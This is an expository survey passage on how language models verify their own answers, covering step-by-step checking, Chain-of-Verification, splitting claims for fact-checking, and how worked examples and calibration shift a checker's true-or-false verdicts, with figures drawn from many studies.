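Ling and colleagues found that in 91.6% of GSM8K problems, the right answer and the most common wrong answer were more than two votes apart, so the check was unlikely to change the outcome. In the other 8.4%, about half of the sampled solutions had the right answer. The check discarded 46.2% of these correct solutions but only 40.6% of the solutions with wrong answers, so the right answers lost more votes.

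Of the discarded solutions with right answers, 76.3% did contain faulty reasoning, so the checker was right to reject most of them. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The solver correctly subtracted to get 0.46 but cited only the statement about April, so the step failed because 0.81 had no cited source.

Together with the share of sound reasoning among the solutions that passed (78.0%), these figures imply that the check caught about 75% of the faulty reasoning that led to right answers, but only 41% of the faulty reasoning that led to wrong ones. This is probably because a missing citation is easy to see and often harmless, while the errors that change the answer are harder to see. The method is therefore more useful to someone who wants sound reasoning than to someone who only wants the right answer.

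### A misreading that every step inherits

In one word problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies in her bank. Her father gives her 27 pennies and her mother gives her 19, and the question is how many pennies she has now. The answer is 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. GPT-3.5-turbo took "pennies" as a unit of money, converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267 instead of 17.

Ling and colleagues report that their check does not catch this misreading. The step cites the right premise, and its arithmetic is correct under the reading the solver chose. Each later step cites the one before it and adds correctly, which gives 313. A checker that reads the word the same way will accept the first step, and a checker of a later step is given only the number 267, not how it was derived. The method hides any statement that a step does not cite in order to remove irrelevant text, but this can also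 remove evidence of a misreading. Here it hides the question, which is about coins and might have exposed the mistake.

### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program requires the solver to write in a special format. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ordinary solution and has a model find the premises of each step afterwards. The premises should be enough to verify the step, and each should be necessary. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one, so the share of true premises the model finds matters most. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B found 98% of them and GPT-4o found 94%.

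The checker then looks for a calculation error in the step alone, and for a logical error in the step together with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that rests on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call such a step an *accumulation error*. In the pennies example, the later additions would be accumulation errors if the checker had caught the first mistake.

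The researchers tested this on solutions by a small Llama model, with step labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. They checked 71 of o1-preview's annotations by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels. The table shows how often each checker labelled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Checker and context | Correct steps | Faulty steps | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
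| Llama-3.1-70B, full solution | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full solution | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The checkers caught more errors but accepted fewer correct steps. Much of the gain on accumulation errors comes from the program that follows the links, because the model no longer has to trace them itself. The drop in accepted correct steps was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models tested. Its accuracy on correct solutions to competition problems fell from 91% to 51%, and it also did worse on average over all the competition problems.

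When GPT-4o inserted mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 86% of the steps correctly, compared with 75% in solutions that had gone wrong naturally. Tests with planted errors can therefore overstate how well a checker will do on naturally occurring ones.

### When every check must pass

Even if a checker rarely rejects a correct step, it can reject many correct solutions when every step has to pass. If it accepts each valid step with probability $a$, and its errors on different steps are independent, it accepts a valid solution of $n$ steps with probability $a^n$. With 95% acceptance per step and ten steps, this is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the checker rejects about 40% of valid solutions.

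If one of the $n$ steps is faulty and the checker accepts a faulty step with probability $f$, the whole solution passes with probability $a^{n-1}f$. The table uses $a=0.95$ and $f=0.5$.

| Steps | Valid solutions accepted | Solutions with one faulty step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 41% |
| 10 | 60% | 32% |
| 20 | 36% | 19% |

Each extra valid step multiplies both pass rates by 0.95, so a valid solution is always 1.9 times as likely to pass as one of the same length with a single faulty step. The checker rejects more solutions as they get longer, but it gets no better at telling valid solutions from flawed ones. Detection rates for whole solutions can also overstate a checker's accuracy, because it may reject a flawed solution over a step that was valid.

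To accept 95% of valid ten-step solutions, the checker would have to accept 99.5% of valid steps. Voting can help if the false rejections are random. If each of three independent votes accepts a valid step 95% of the time, the step passes 99.3% of the time and a valid ten-step solution passes 93% of the time. The rise from 86% to 92% on AddSub suggests that the gain is smaller in practice, because some valid steps fail repeatedly. If false rejections are concentrated in a few solutions, however, more of the other valid solutions pass than the formula predicts.

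### Asking questions about a draft

Factual text may have no chain of steps to follow. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes Chain-of-Verification, a method that turns a draft into a set of smaller questions. In one example, the prompt asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The method has four stages.

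1. The model writes a draft.
2. It plans questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers them (Chicago).
4. It writes a new answer that takes the results into account, and leaves her out.

The main design choice is whether the model can see the draft at the third stage. In the *joint* version, the model produces the questions and their answers in one prompt with the draft in view, so it may repeat a mistake from the draft. In the *two-step* version, a new prompt contains all the questions but not the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt. The *factor+revise* version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft.

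Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. For the easier lists, the model had to name people of a given profession born in a given city. The harder lists came from Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films. The researchers also had the model write biographies, which an automatic system scored by the percentage of facts it judged correct.

| Version | Right names per easier list | Wrong names per easier list | Share right, easier lists | Share right, harder lists | Biography score |
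|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

On the easier lists, checking with the draft in view removed two thirds of the wrong names. Hiding the draft removed more of them and lost few additional right names. On the harder lists, most of the improvement came from hiding the draft. The tests were small, though. Across the 56 easier lists, the two-step version left about 38 wrong names, compared with 55 for the joint version. For biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the model detecting that an answer contradicted the draft.

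The model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its drafts were right. The two figures measure different tasks, but they suggest the model had information it didn't use in its drafts.

The model also did better when it asked itself open questions instead of yes-or-no questions. On the harder lists, with the draft hidden, 22% of names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. An open question avoids this because the model has to produce a fact, which can then contradict the draft. Masking a number in a backward check works in much the same way.

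Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying it, but the answers still come from the same model. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for a person, it will probably give that birthplace both times. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where the method may confirm wrong answers because it lacks outside data.

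### Splitting a long answer into claims

A related method splits a long answer into short claims, judges each one and combines the verdicts. Most systems of this kind also give the checker documents to consult, so they are not pure self-verification, but the splitting raises the same problems either way. The usual rule is that a text $C$ is true only if all its claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are true:

$$C \text{ is true} \iff c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_n$$

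Checking claims separately is a reliable way to judge a whole text only if the text entails every claim and the claims together entail the text. The checker may reject a true text if the split adds something the text did not state, and may accept a false one if the split leaves something out. For example, splitting "The factory closed because the dam failed" into "the factory closed" and "the dam failed" drops the causal claim, so both parts can be true even if the factory closed because of a strike. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

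Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which a checker was right about a whole text but wrong after it was split into claims. They found four kinds of fault in the splitting: missing context, vague wording, needless fragments and changes of meaning. One passage listed factors that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on. FActScore, a widely used splitting method, turned part of it into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't mention the Su-57 or its success.

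Adding the missing words back makes a claim easier to understand but less isolated. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by leaving the fragments unchanged and scoring the evidence for each one against the full claim.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

In 2024, *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialised fact-checking model of the same name, reported almost no change for GPT-4 when it judged split claims. The results for specialised checkers were mixed, and the cost rose two to four times. Hu and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off. If $A(k)$ is the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, the gain from splitting is:

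$$A(k_{\text{split}})(1-E)-A(k_{\text{whole}})(1-e)$$

Here $e$ is the chance of an error from searching for evidence once, and $E$ is the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and searching for every part. Short claims are easier to judge, so the first accuracy is higher, but $E$ grows with the number of claims. A weak checker can gain more from easier claims than a strong one.

Their experiments broadly fit this account. On sentences from Wikipedia, the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, an older checker, rose from 54.8% on whole claims to 56.9% after a FActScore split, while that of the stronger MiniCheck fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. The effect of splitting also depended on the length of the text. This was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a checker's positive verdicts are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. Six-sentence passages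 scored 0.68 when judged whole, 0.79 when split into two claims and 0.68 again when split into nine. Single sentences scored highest when judged whole, at 0.94, and fell to 0.85 when split into nine claims.

Some apparent gains from splitting answers into claims may only reflect a different threshold for a positive verdict. Splitting longer ChatGPT answers with FActScore raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48% to 68%, but its balanced accuracy went from 56.8% to 56.3%. This suggests that splitting changed how readily MiniCheck gave a positive verdict without helping it separate true answers from false ones.

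The rule for combining verdicts can have the same effect. To avoid rejecting a text over one mistaken verdict, Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores and accepted texts that scored above 0.5. A text with three claims scored at 0.95 and one at 0.1 gets 0.30 and fails. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.1, it gets 0.51 and passes, even though the checker nearly rejected one claim.

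Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, found a larger loss from splitting. Across five test sets, MiniCheck averaged 73.3% on whole claims and 65.7% after they were split. The largest drop, from 67.0% to 53.1%, was on claims that require linking four facts, although splitting should make such complex claims easier to check. This is probably because each fact in these claims helps to identify the next, and splitting breaks those links, whereas a long text can contain several separate facts.

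They also give an example of a needless fragment. From the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches, GPT-4o extracted "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team". If every fragment must pass, this true but useless one only adds another chance of wrongly rejecting the whole claim. Zheng and Lee prefer to let a model reason through the whole claim in a single chain of thought, because GPT-4o already tends to examine the key facts in turn when it does this. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 82.1%, against 77.0% for o1-preview, but the training makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is due to keeping the claim whole.

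Other researchers still split claims, but choose the size of the pieces to suit the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that checkers were most confident at different claim sizes, with one doing best at a single fact per claim and another at four. They trained a small program to decide when to keep splitting a claim, and rewarded it for making the checker more confident. On claims from the search service Perplexity that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points over earlier methods. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy barely improved.

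Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to split texts into claims, rewarding it for correct final verdicts and for clear, complete claims. With MiniCheck as the checker, the model reached an average F1 of 71.8%, compared with 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. It produced about 8 claims per text instead of 23. If a checker independently accepted each true claim 95% of the time, and accepted a text only when every claim passed, it would accept 66% of true texts with 8 claims and 31% with 23.

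Splitting a claim well may still help little without the right evidence for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this with Qwen3-14B on rumours from Twitter. The model scored an F1 of 0.564 when it judged whole claims. F1 rose to 0.627 when human annotators supplied a verdict for each part and the passage supporting that verdict. When each part came with the same full set of articles instead, the gain was too small to be reliable, even with the human verdicts. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims, adding the parts without verdicts or matched passages lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

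A model that checks itself has no human verdicts to rely on. When Qwen3-14B used its own verdicts on the parts, F1 was 0.596 with matched passages, but results varied enough between runs that the gain over judging whole claims is uncertain. With repeated articles, F1 fell to 0.434, well below the score for judging whole claims, because wrong verdicts on the parts led to wrong final verdicts. With matched passages, F1 was almost the same, at 0.584, when the verdicts on the parts came from a separate model that was worse at judging them. That model answered "unverified" for 35% of the parts, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B, and Akhter and colleagues found that withholding a verdict did less damage than giving a wrong one.

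## How worked examples move a true-or-false verdict

The worked examples in a checking prompt can make a checker better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They can also make it stricter or more lenient without improving its judgement, just as checking steps one at a time or splitting an answer into claims can. Accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened.

### The gap between two scores

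When the checker answers in one word, only two of its raw scores matter, $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$. At a temperature of 1, P(True) depends only on the gap $g$ between them:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad g=z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a P(True) of 0.5, a gap of +1 gives 0.73 and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. Adding a set of worked examples $E$ changes the gap for a case $x$ from $g_0(x)$ to:

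$$g_E(x)=g_0(x)+b_E+h_E(x)$$

The term $b_E$ is the label bias that the examples introduce. It is the same for every case, so it acts like a change of threshold. The term $h_E(x)$ differs from case to case. For instance, an example showing that an answer in the wrong unit counts as false may lower the gap for answers with that fault and leave the others unchanged, which would improve discrimination. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) uses a constant added to one verdict's score to interpret an experiment on models that judge answers.

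A constant shift can be justified. If the examples are a random sample of the solver's answers and most are right, the next answer is probably right too. *Represented but misread* calculates how large such a shift should be when a prompt states how common AI-written texts are. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the gap for every text by ln 16, or 2.77. *Base* models, which have had only their initial training on text, moved by less than this, and most models trained further as assistants moved by more. But if a prompt writer picks three true examples and one false one for convenience, the mix carries no information about the next case, and any shift it causes is an error.

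### A numerical model

Suppose the gaps follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The checker outputs "true" when the gap is above 0.

| Effect of the examples | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Every gap rises by 1 | 98% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Every gap falls by 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
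| The two averages move apart, to +1.5 and −1.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |

Adding a constant to every gap leaves the cases in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.92 and only the last row describes a better checker. The order stays the same whatever the shape of the curves, so this result doesn't depend on the assumption of equal spreads, which Cacioli found to be false in practice.

A lean towards "true" can look like an improvement when judged by accuracy alone, as in the first section's example. If 80% of the solver's answers are right, the upward shift raises the checker's accuracy from 84% to 88%.

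Some programs pick new examples for each question, so the shift from label bias varies between questions and can reduce discrimination. If the shift varies independently of the answer, with a standard deviation of 1, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84, because some wrong answers get a more favourable prompt than some right ones.

### The most common label and the last one

Most of the early evidence comes from tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports three biases in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The model favoured the most common label among the examples (*majority label bias*), labels that appeared near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*) and words common in its training text (*common token bias*).

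The last example could influence the model more than the majority label did. When a version with 2.7 billion parameters saw three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Reversing the order of two examples, one of each label, reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The model also copied answers from the examples when there was no fixed set of labels. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the examples, although only 24.7% should have.

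Zhao and colleagues say the combined result is typically "a simple shift". With one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. The scores already separated positive from negative reviews well, but the examples had pushed many negative reviews above 0.5.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples, two positive and two negative. Accuracy on film reviews ranged from about 50% to over 85% depending on the order. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, as a shift would. But no pattern of labels worked well for every model, so a simple preference for the last label cannot fully explain the effect of order. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with the version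 about half that size. Correcting the bias towards one label raised accuracy a lot but left large differences between orders, which suggests that order also affects how the model judges individual cases.

More recently, *Order Matters* (2025) reports that good examples often give poor results in a bad order, and that an order that works everywhere is hard to find. The position of the whole block of examples also matters. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tried different positions with ten open models and got the most stable and accurate results with the examples at the start of the prompt, with gains of up to 6 points. Small models were the most sensitive, and large ones were slightly affected on complex tasks.

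### Wrong labels and lopsided labels

Which labels appear in the examples can matter more than whether they are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 examples, used each model in two ways, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the labels with unrelated English words lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. Most of the models also did worse when the example text came from an unrelated source.

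They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. But GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. The experiment also did not test a lopsided mix of labels, because the random labels came in roughly equal numbers.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested lopsided sets of examples on six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. One task was to label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right after seven cat examples and one dog example, but none after eight cat examples. A single dog example restored full accuracy when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

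The sharp drop between seven and eight suggests that the models do more than favour the majority. Liu argues that they treat the labels in the examples as the only possible answers. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar", the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%, even though the nonsense words varied. By analogy, a model may nearly rule out "false" when every example in a checking prompt ends in "true".

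The test counted only dog descriptions, so a pure shift would produce the same collapse as a loss of discrimination. Evidence from inside Llama-3.2-1B favours a shift or something close to it. A language model computes its output in successive layers, and Liu read the intermediate results as if they were final answers. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, the right label was ahead in nearly every case, even with eight misleading examples, but by layer 14 it was never ahead. Later layers apparently overrode the right answer after earlier ones had computed it.

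With plain prompts, the effect persisted in two instruction-tuned models, which did 52 to 87 points worse when all the examples had the same label than when the labels were balanced. Using the chat format reduced the difference to 18 points for a Llama model and reversed it for a Qwen model. Liu did not test models that reason before they answer.

### Bias that comes from the words

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sorted the causes into three types.

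- *Vanilla-label bias* comes from the label words themselves. GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist" in a test with equal numbers of each, as Zhao and colleagues had found. In a checking prompt, "true" and "false" may lean differently from "yes" and "no".
- *Context-label bias* comes from the rest of the prompt, including the examples, their order and the template.
- *Domain-label bias* comes from the vocabulary of the cases. Medical notes contain words that usually occur near "sick", so a model may call healthy patients sick.

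In one test of domain-label bias, GPT-J received random words in place of the text it was meant to classify. With ordinary English words, its output favored neither "hate" nor "neutral". With words drawn at random from a set of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the tweets themselves were almost evenly divided between the two labels. On tasks with a strong bias of this type, neither increasing the number of examples to 16 nor using larger versions of GPT-3 solved the problem.

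*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, which depends on how many tokens a label has. This bias could affect a checker that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" if one word has more tokens than the other.

### Larger models and models that reason

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias in ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. They used two measures because one can miss what the other finds. The *bias score* shows how far the model's average probabilities are from an even split. If a model always gives "true" 0.55 and "false" 0.45, its bias score is only 0.05, but it says "true" every time. The second measure compares the accuracy for each label:

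$$\text{RSD}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the accuracies for each label}}{\text{overall accuracy}}$$

When the two labels are equally common, this measure is 0 if the model is equally accurate on both and 1 if it always gives the same label. In the numerical model above, a shift of 1 in either direction gives a value of 0.32.

Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more on this measure with zero or two examples and about 0.4 with eight, and adding more hardly helped. Larger size and instruction tuning made accuracy more even across labels, but the bias score was often worse after tuning. Reif and Schwartz infer that the tuned models became more confident on some labels than on others.

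Later studies mostly measure accuracy, which shows whether examples help but not whether they do so through a shift or through better discrimination. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports an average gain of 23.9 points on sorting news by topic but only 3.4 on legal text, across 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples on both. Larger models do seem less easily distracted. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), adding irrelevant material to correct examples of logical reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the hardest problems by 9.3% and the 72B version's by 4.9%, while the scores of stronger recent models stayed within about 2%.

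Examples can also help current models do a task they would otherwise fail. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested this with networks of fruit names, in which the model had to find the item two steps to the right. With 32 examples and no written reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra answered correctly more than 80% of the time. A bias towards one label could not explain this accuracy, because the correct fruit changed from case to case.

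If a checker writes out its reasoning first, the gap at the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the examples. Suppose the checker has written that its own result differs from the candidate answer, and the gap is −6. A shift of +1 raises P(True) from 0.2% to 0.7%, which makes no practical difference. The same shift could decide the verdict if the reasoning were inconclusive. The examples can also affect the reasoning, for instance if every worked check in the prompt ends in agreement.

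Reasoning reduces at least one related bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a long chain of thought performed almost equally well wherever the relevant information was in the prompt. It also found that using each option label equally often in the examples could worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. That bias favours an answer's place in a list rather than "true" or "false", but the result suggests that balancing the examples does not guarantee balanced answers.

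Worked examples may not help reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that even relevant, high-quality examples lowered accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In *Absurd World* (2026), which alters the rules of everyday situations to test reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. Both papers measured problem solving, so their results do not show whether examples would make a model more likely to answer "true" or "false".

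### Correcting the lean with an empty case

Zhao and colleagues introduced *contextual calibration* to estimate a model's bias toward one label. The examples stay in the prompt, but "N/A", which has no content, replaces the real case. If the model still gives one label a higher probability, the method treats the difference as bias from the prompt and removes it.

Suppose a checker gives "true" 0.7 and "false" 0.3 for the empty case, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real case. The calculation has two steps.

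1. Divide each probability for the real case by the one for the empty case. This gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "true" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "false".
2. Divide both results by their sum so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.39 and 0.61.

The verdict changes from true to false because the real case got less support for "true" than an empty one did. The method subtracts the empty case's gap of 0.85 from the real case's gap of 0.41, which gives −0.44. This is the same as raising the cut-off for P(True) from 0.5 to 0.7.

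The correction worked well where the scores already separated the cases. With four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.4%, and with eight examples it fell from 66.2% to 65.5%. RTE is closer to answer checking than news sorting is, because both require the model to compare two texts.

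An empty case can itself bias the model toward one label when the prompt has two parts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out that if the question and the answer are both "N/A", the model may prefer the positive label because they match. Contextual calibration then treats this preference as a bias from the examples and shifts real cases too far toward the negative label. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the method lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

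A checking prompt has the same two parts, a question and an answer. Blanking out only the answer could cause the opposite error, because the checker would be right to call a blank answer false. The method would then correct for this verdict as if it were bias and push its verdicts on real answers towards "true".

Fei and colleagues replace "N/A" with random words from the cases, so the estimate includes domain-label bias. On three sets of tweets, GPT-3's average F1 with eight examples was 47 without correction, 50 with contextual calibration and 62 with random words. But random words don't form a real question and answer either. On Zhou and colleagues' question-and-sentence test, their method lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.6%.

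### Correcting it with a batch of real cases

*Batch calibration*, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses real cases without needing their correct labels. It averages the scores for each label over a batch and subtracts the averages from each case. With two labels and $M$ cases, this amounts to subtracting the average gap:

$$g'(x_i)=g(x_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}g(x_j)$$

For example, gaps of 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 and −0.4 give three "true" verdicts. Subtracting their average, 1.0, leaves corrected gaps of 1.5, 0.5, −0.6 and −1.4, which give only two. In the experiments, about ten cases were enough for a good estimate. With one worked example for each label in the prompt, the method raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

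Both methods subtract a constant, so neither can improve AUROC or change which of several candidate answers scores highest when all are judged with the same worked examples. They matter when a user needs a verdict on a single answer.

Both methods also assume a neutral rate of "true". Contextual calibration assumes that an empty case should score 50%, and batch calibration assumes that the average gap should be 0. The second assumption is wrong for a good solver, whose answers should get more "true" verdicts than "false" ones. Suppose the solver in the numerical model is right 90% of the time and the checker has no bias. The average gap is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Subtracting it would reduce the share of wrong answers accepted from 16% to 4%, but it would also reduce the share of right answers accepted from 84% to 58%, so the checker's accuracy would fall from 84% to 62%.

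The correction also made some results worse. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.4% on one test of whether two sentences mean the same, and from 82.6% to 79.6% on another. Zhou and colleagues offer a version with adjustable strength, which multiplies the average by a number $\gamma$ before subtracting it, so that 0 gives no correction and 1 gives the full correction. Choosing $\gamma$ with labelled cases raised average accuracy for PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. To choose $\gamma$ this way for self-verification, someone has to find out which of a sample of the solver's answers are right.

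Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration substantially worsened label bias in instruction-tuned models. Their own method estimates the bias from the model's predictions on the worked examples, whose labels are known. With 8 or 16 examples in the prompt, this method left less bias than the others they tested, but did not eliminate it.

A single correction may also be wrong for individual cases. Liu found that contextual calibration still left a 40-point loss on the dog-and-cat task, so one-label examples did more than add the constant lean that can be measured with an empty case. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) considers programs that choose new examples for each case, which changes the lean each time. Estimating the lean for every case requires extra model runs, which can take too much computation for real-time use.

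## What experiments with worked examples found

Researchers found most of these biases in labelling tasks, such as sorting film reviews or news stories. Few have varied the examples in a prompt that asks whether an answer is correct. Where they published their counts, readers can work out whether the examples improved the checker's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones or only moved its threshold for accepting an answer.

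### Changing the mix of verdicts

Ahmad and colleagues ran the most direct test. A small video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered questions about short clips. The checker, Llama-3.1-8B, then received each question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and replied "yes" if the two answers matched or "no" if they didn't. Its prompt included four worked examples, one, two or three of which had the verdict "yes".

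The questions came from two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. For each, two people labelled 200 answers without seeing the checker's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. The answers stayed the same when the examples in the prompt changed, so any change in the verdicts came from the checker. By the human labels, 113 of the NExT-QA answers (56.5%) were right and 87 were wrong. The table gives the published counts for NExT-QA and the error rates and $d'$ calculated from them.

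| Examples | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (of 87) | Right answers rejected (of 113) | Agreement with humans | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 (38%) | 30 (27%) | 68.5% | 0.93 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 (46%) | 42 (37%) | 59.0% | 0.43 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 (38%) | 36 (32%) | 65.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 (76%) | 7 (6%) | 63.5% | 0.84 |

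With three "yes" examples, the checker accepted 76% of the wrong answers, about twice as many as with most of the other sets, and it rejected hardly any right ones. Its $d'$ stayed within the range of the other sets, while its $c$ fell from about −0.1 to −1.1. The examples therefore made the checker much more lenient without making it noticeably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. (With samples of this size, each $d'$ is uncertain by about 0.4 either way, so the differences between the other sets may be chance.)

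Agreement with the human labels was 63.5% for the yes-heavy set and between 59.0% and 68.5% for the others, so it would not have revealed the problem. On MSVD-QA, the yes-heavy set similarly raised the false acceptance rate from between 42% and 48% to 71%, and $d'$ was again within the range of the other sets.

On the full NExT-QA test, the checker accepted 82% of the video model's answers when given the yes-heavy examples and about 55% when given the other three sets. A researcher who used the checker to measure accuracy could therefore report a gain of about 27 points that came only from changing the examples in the checker's prompt.

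### Why the shift went only one way

The set with three "no" verdicts did not cause a matching drop in acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the checker already tended to answer "yes", so extra "yes" examples would strengthen that tendency, while "no" examples would first have to offset it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) lists high false positive rates among the common weaknesses of such checkers.

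But the explanation fits the NExT-QA figures poorly. With balanced examples, the checker accepted slightly fewer answers than the human labellers did, so it had no visible bias to cancel. If the examples only added a constant to the difference between the two verdicts' scores, a no-heavy set should have lowered acceptance about as much as a yes-heavy set raised it. The researchers did not record those scores, which would have tested their explanation directly.

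The sets of examples may also have differed in ways other than the mix of verdicts. There was only one yes-heavy set and one no-heavy set, and each contained different cases. The yes-heavy set had more questions about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that judged accuracy differed by only about nine points between types of question, too little to explain a jump of almost 30 points. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because the nine-point difference is between types of question being judged, not types of question in the examples. The sets may also have ended on different verdicts, and which verdict comes last can matter as much as the overall mix.

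A single worked example gave less stable results than four. When five randomly drawn examples were each used alone, the checker accepted between 53% and 71% of NExT-QA answers, compared with 55% without examples. That spread of 18 points compares with only 4 points among the sets of four examples that were not yes-heavy. Testing only the most favourable single example would have shown a gain of 16 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which could be chance. In the single-example runs, the video model received the same example and may have changed its answers too, so part of the spread may not come from the checker.

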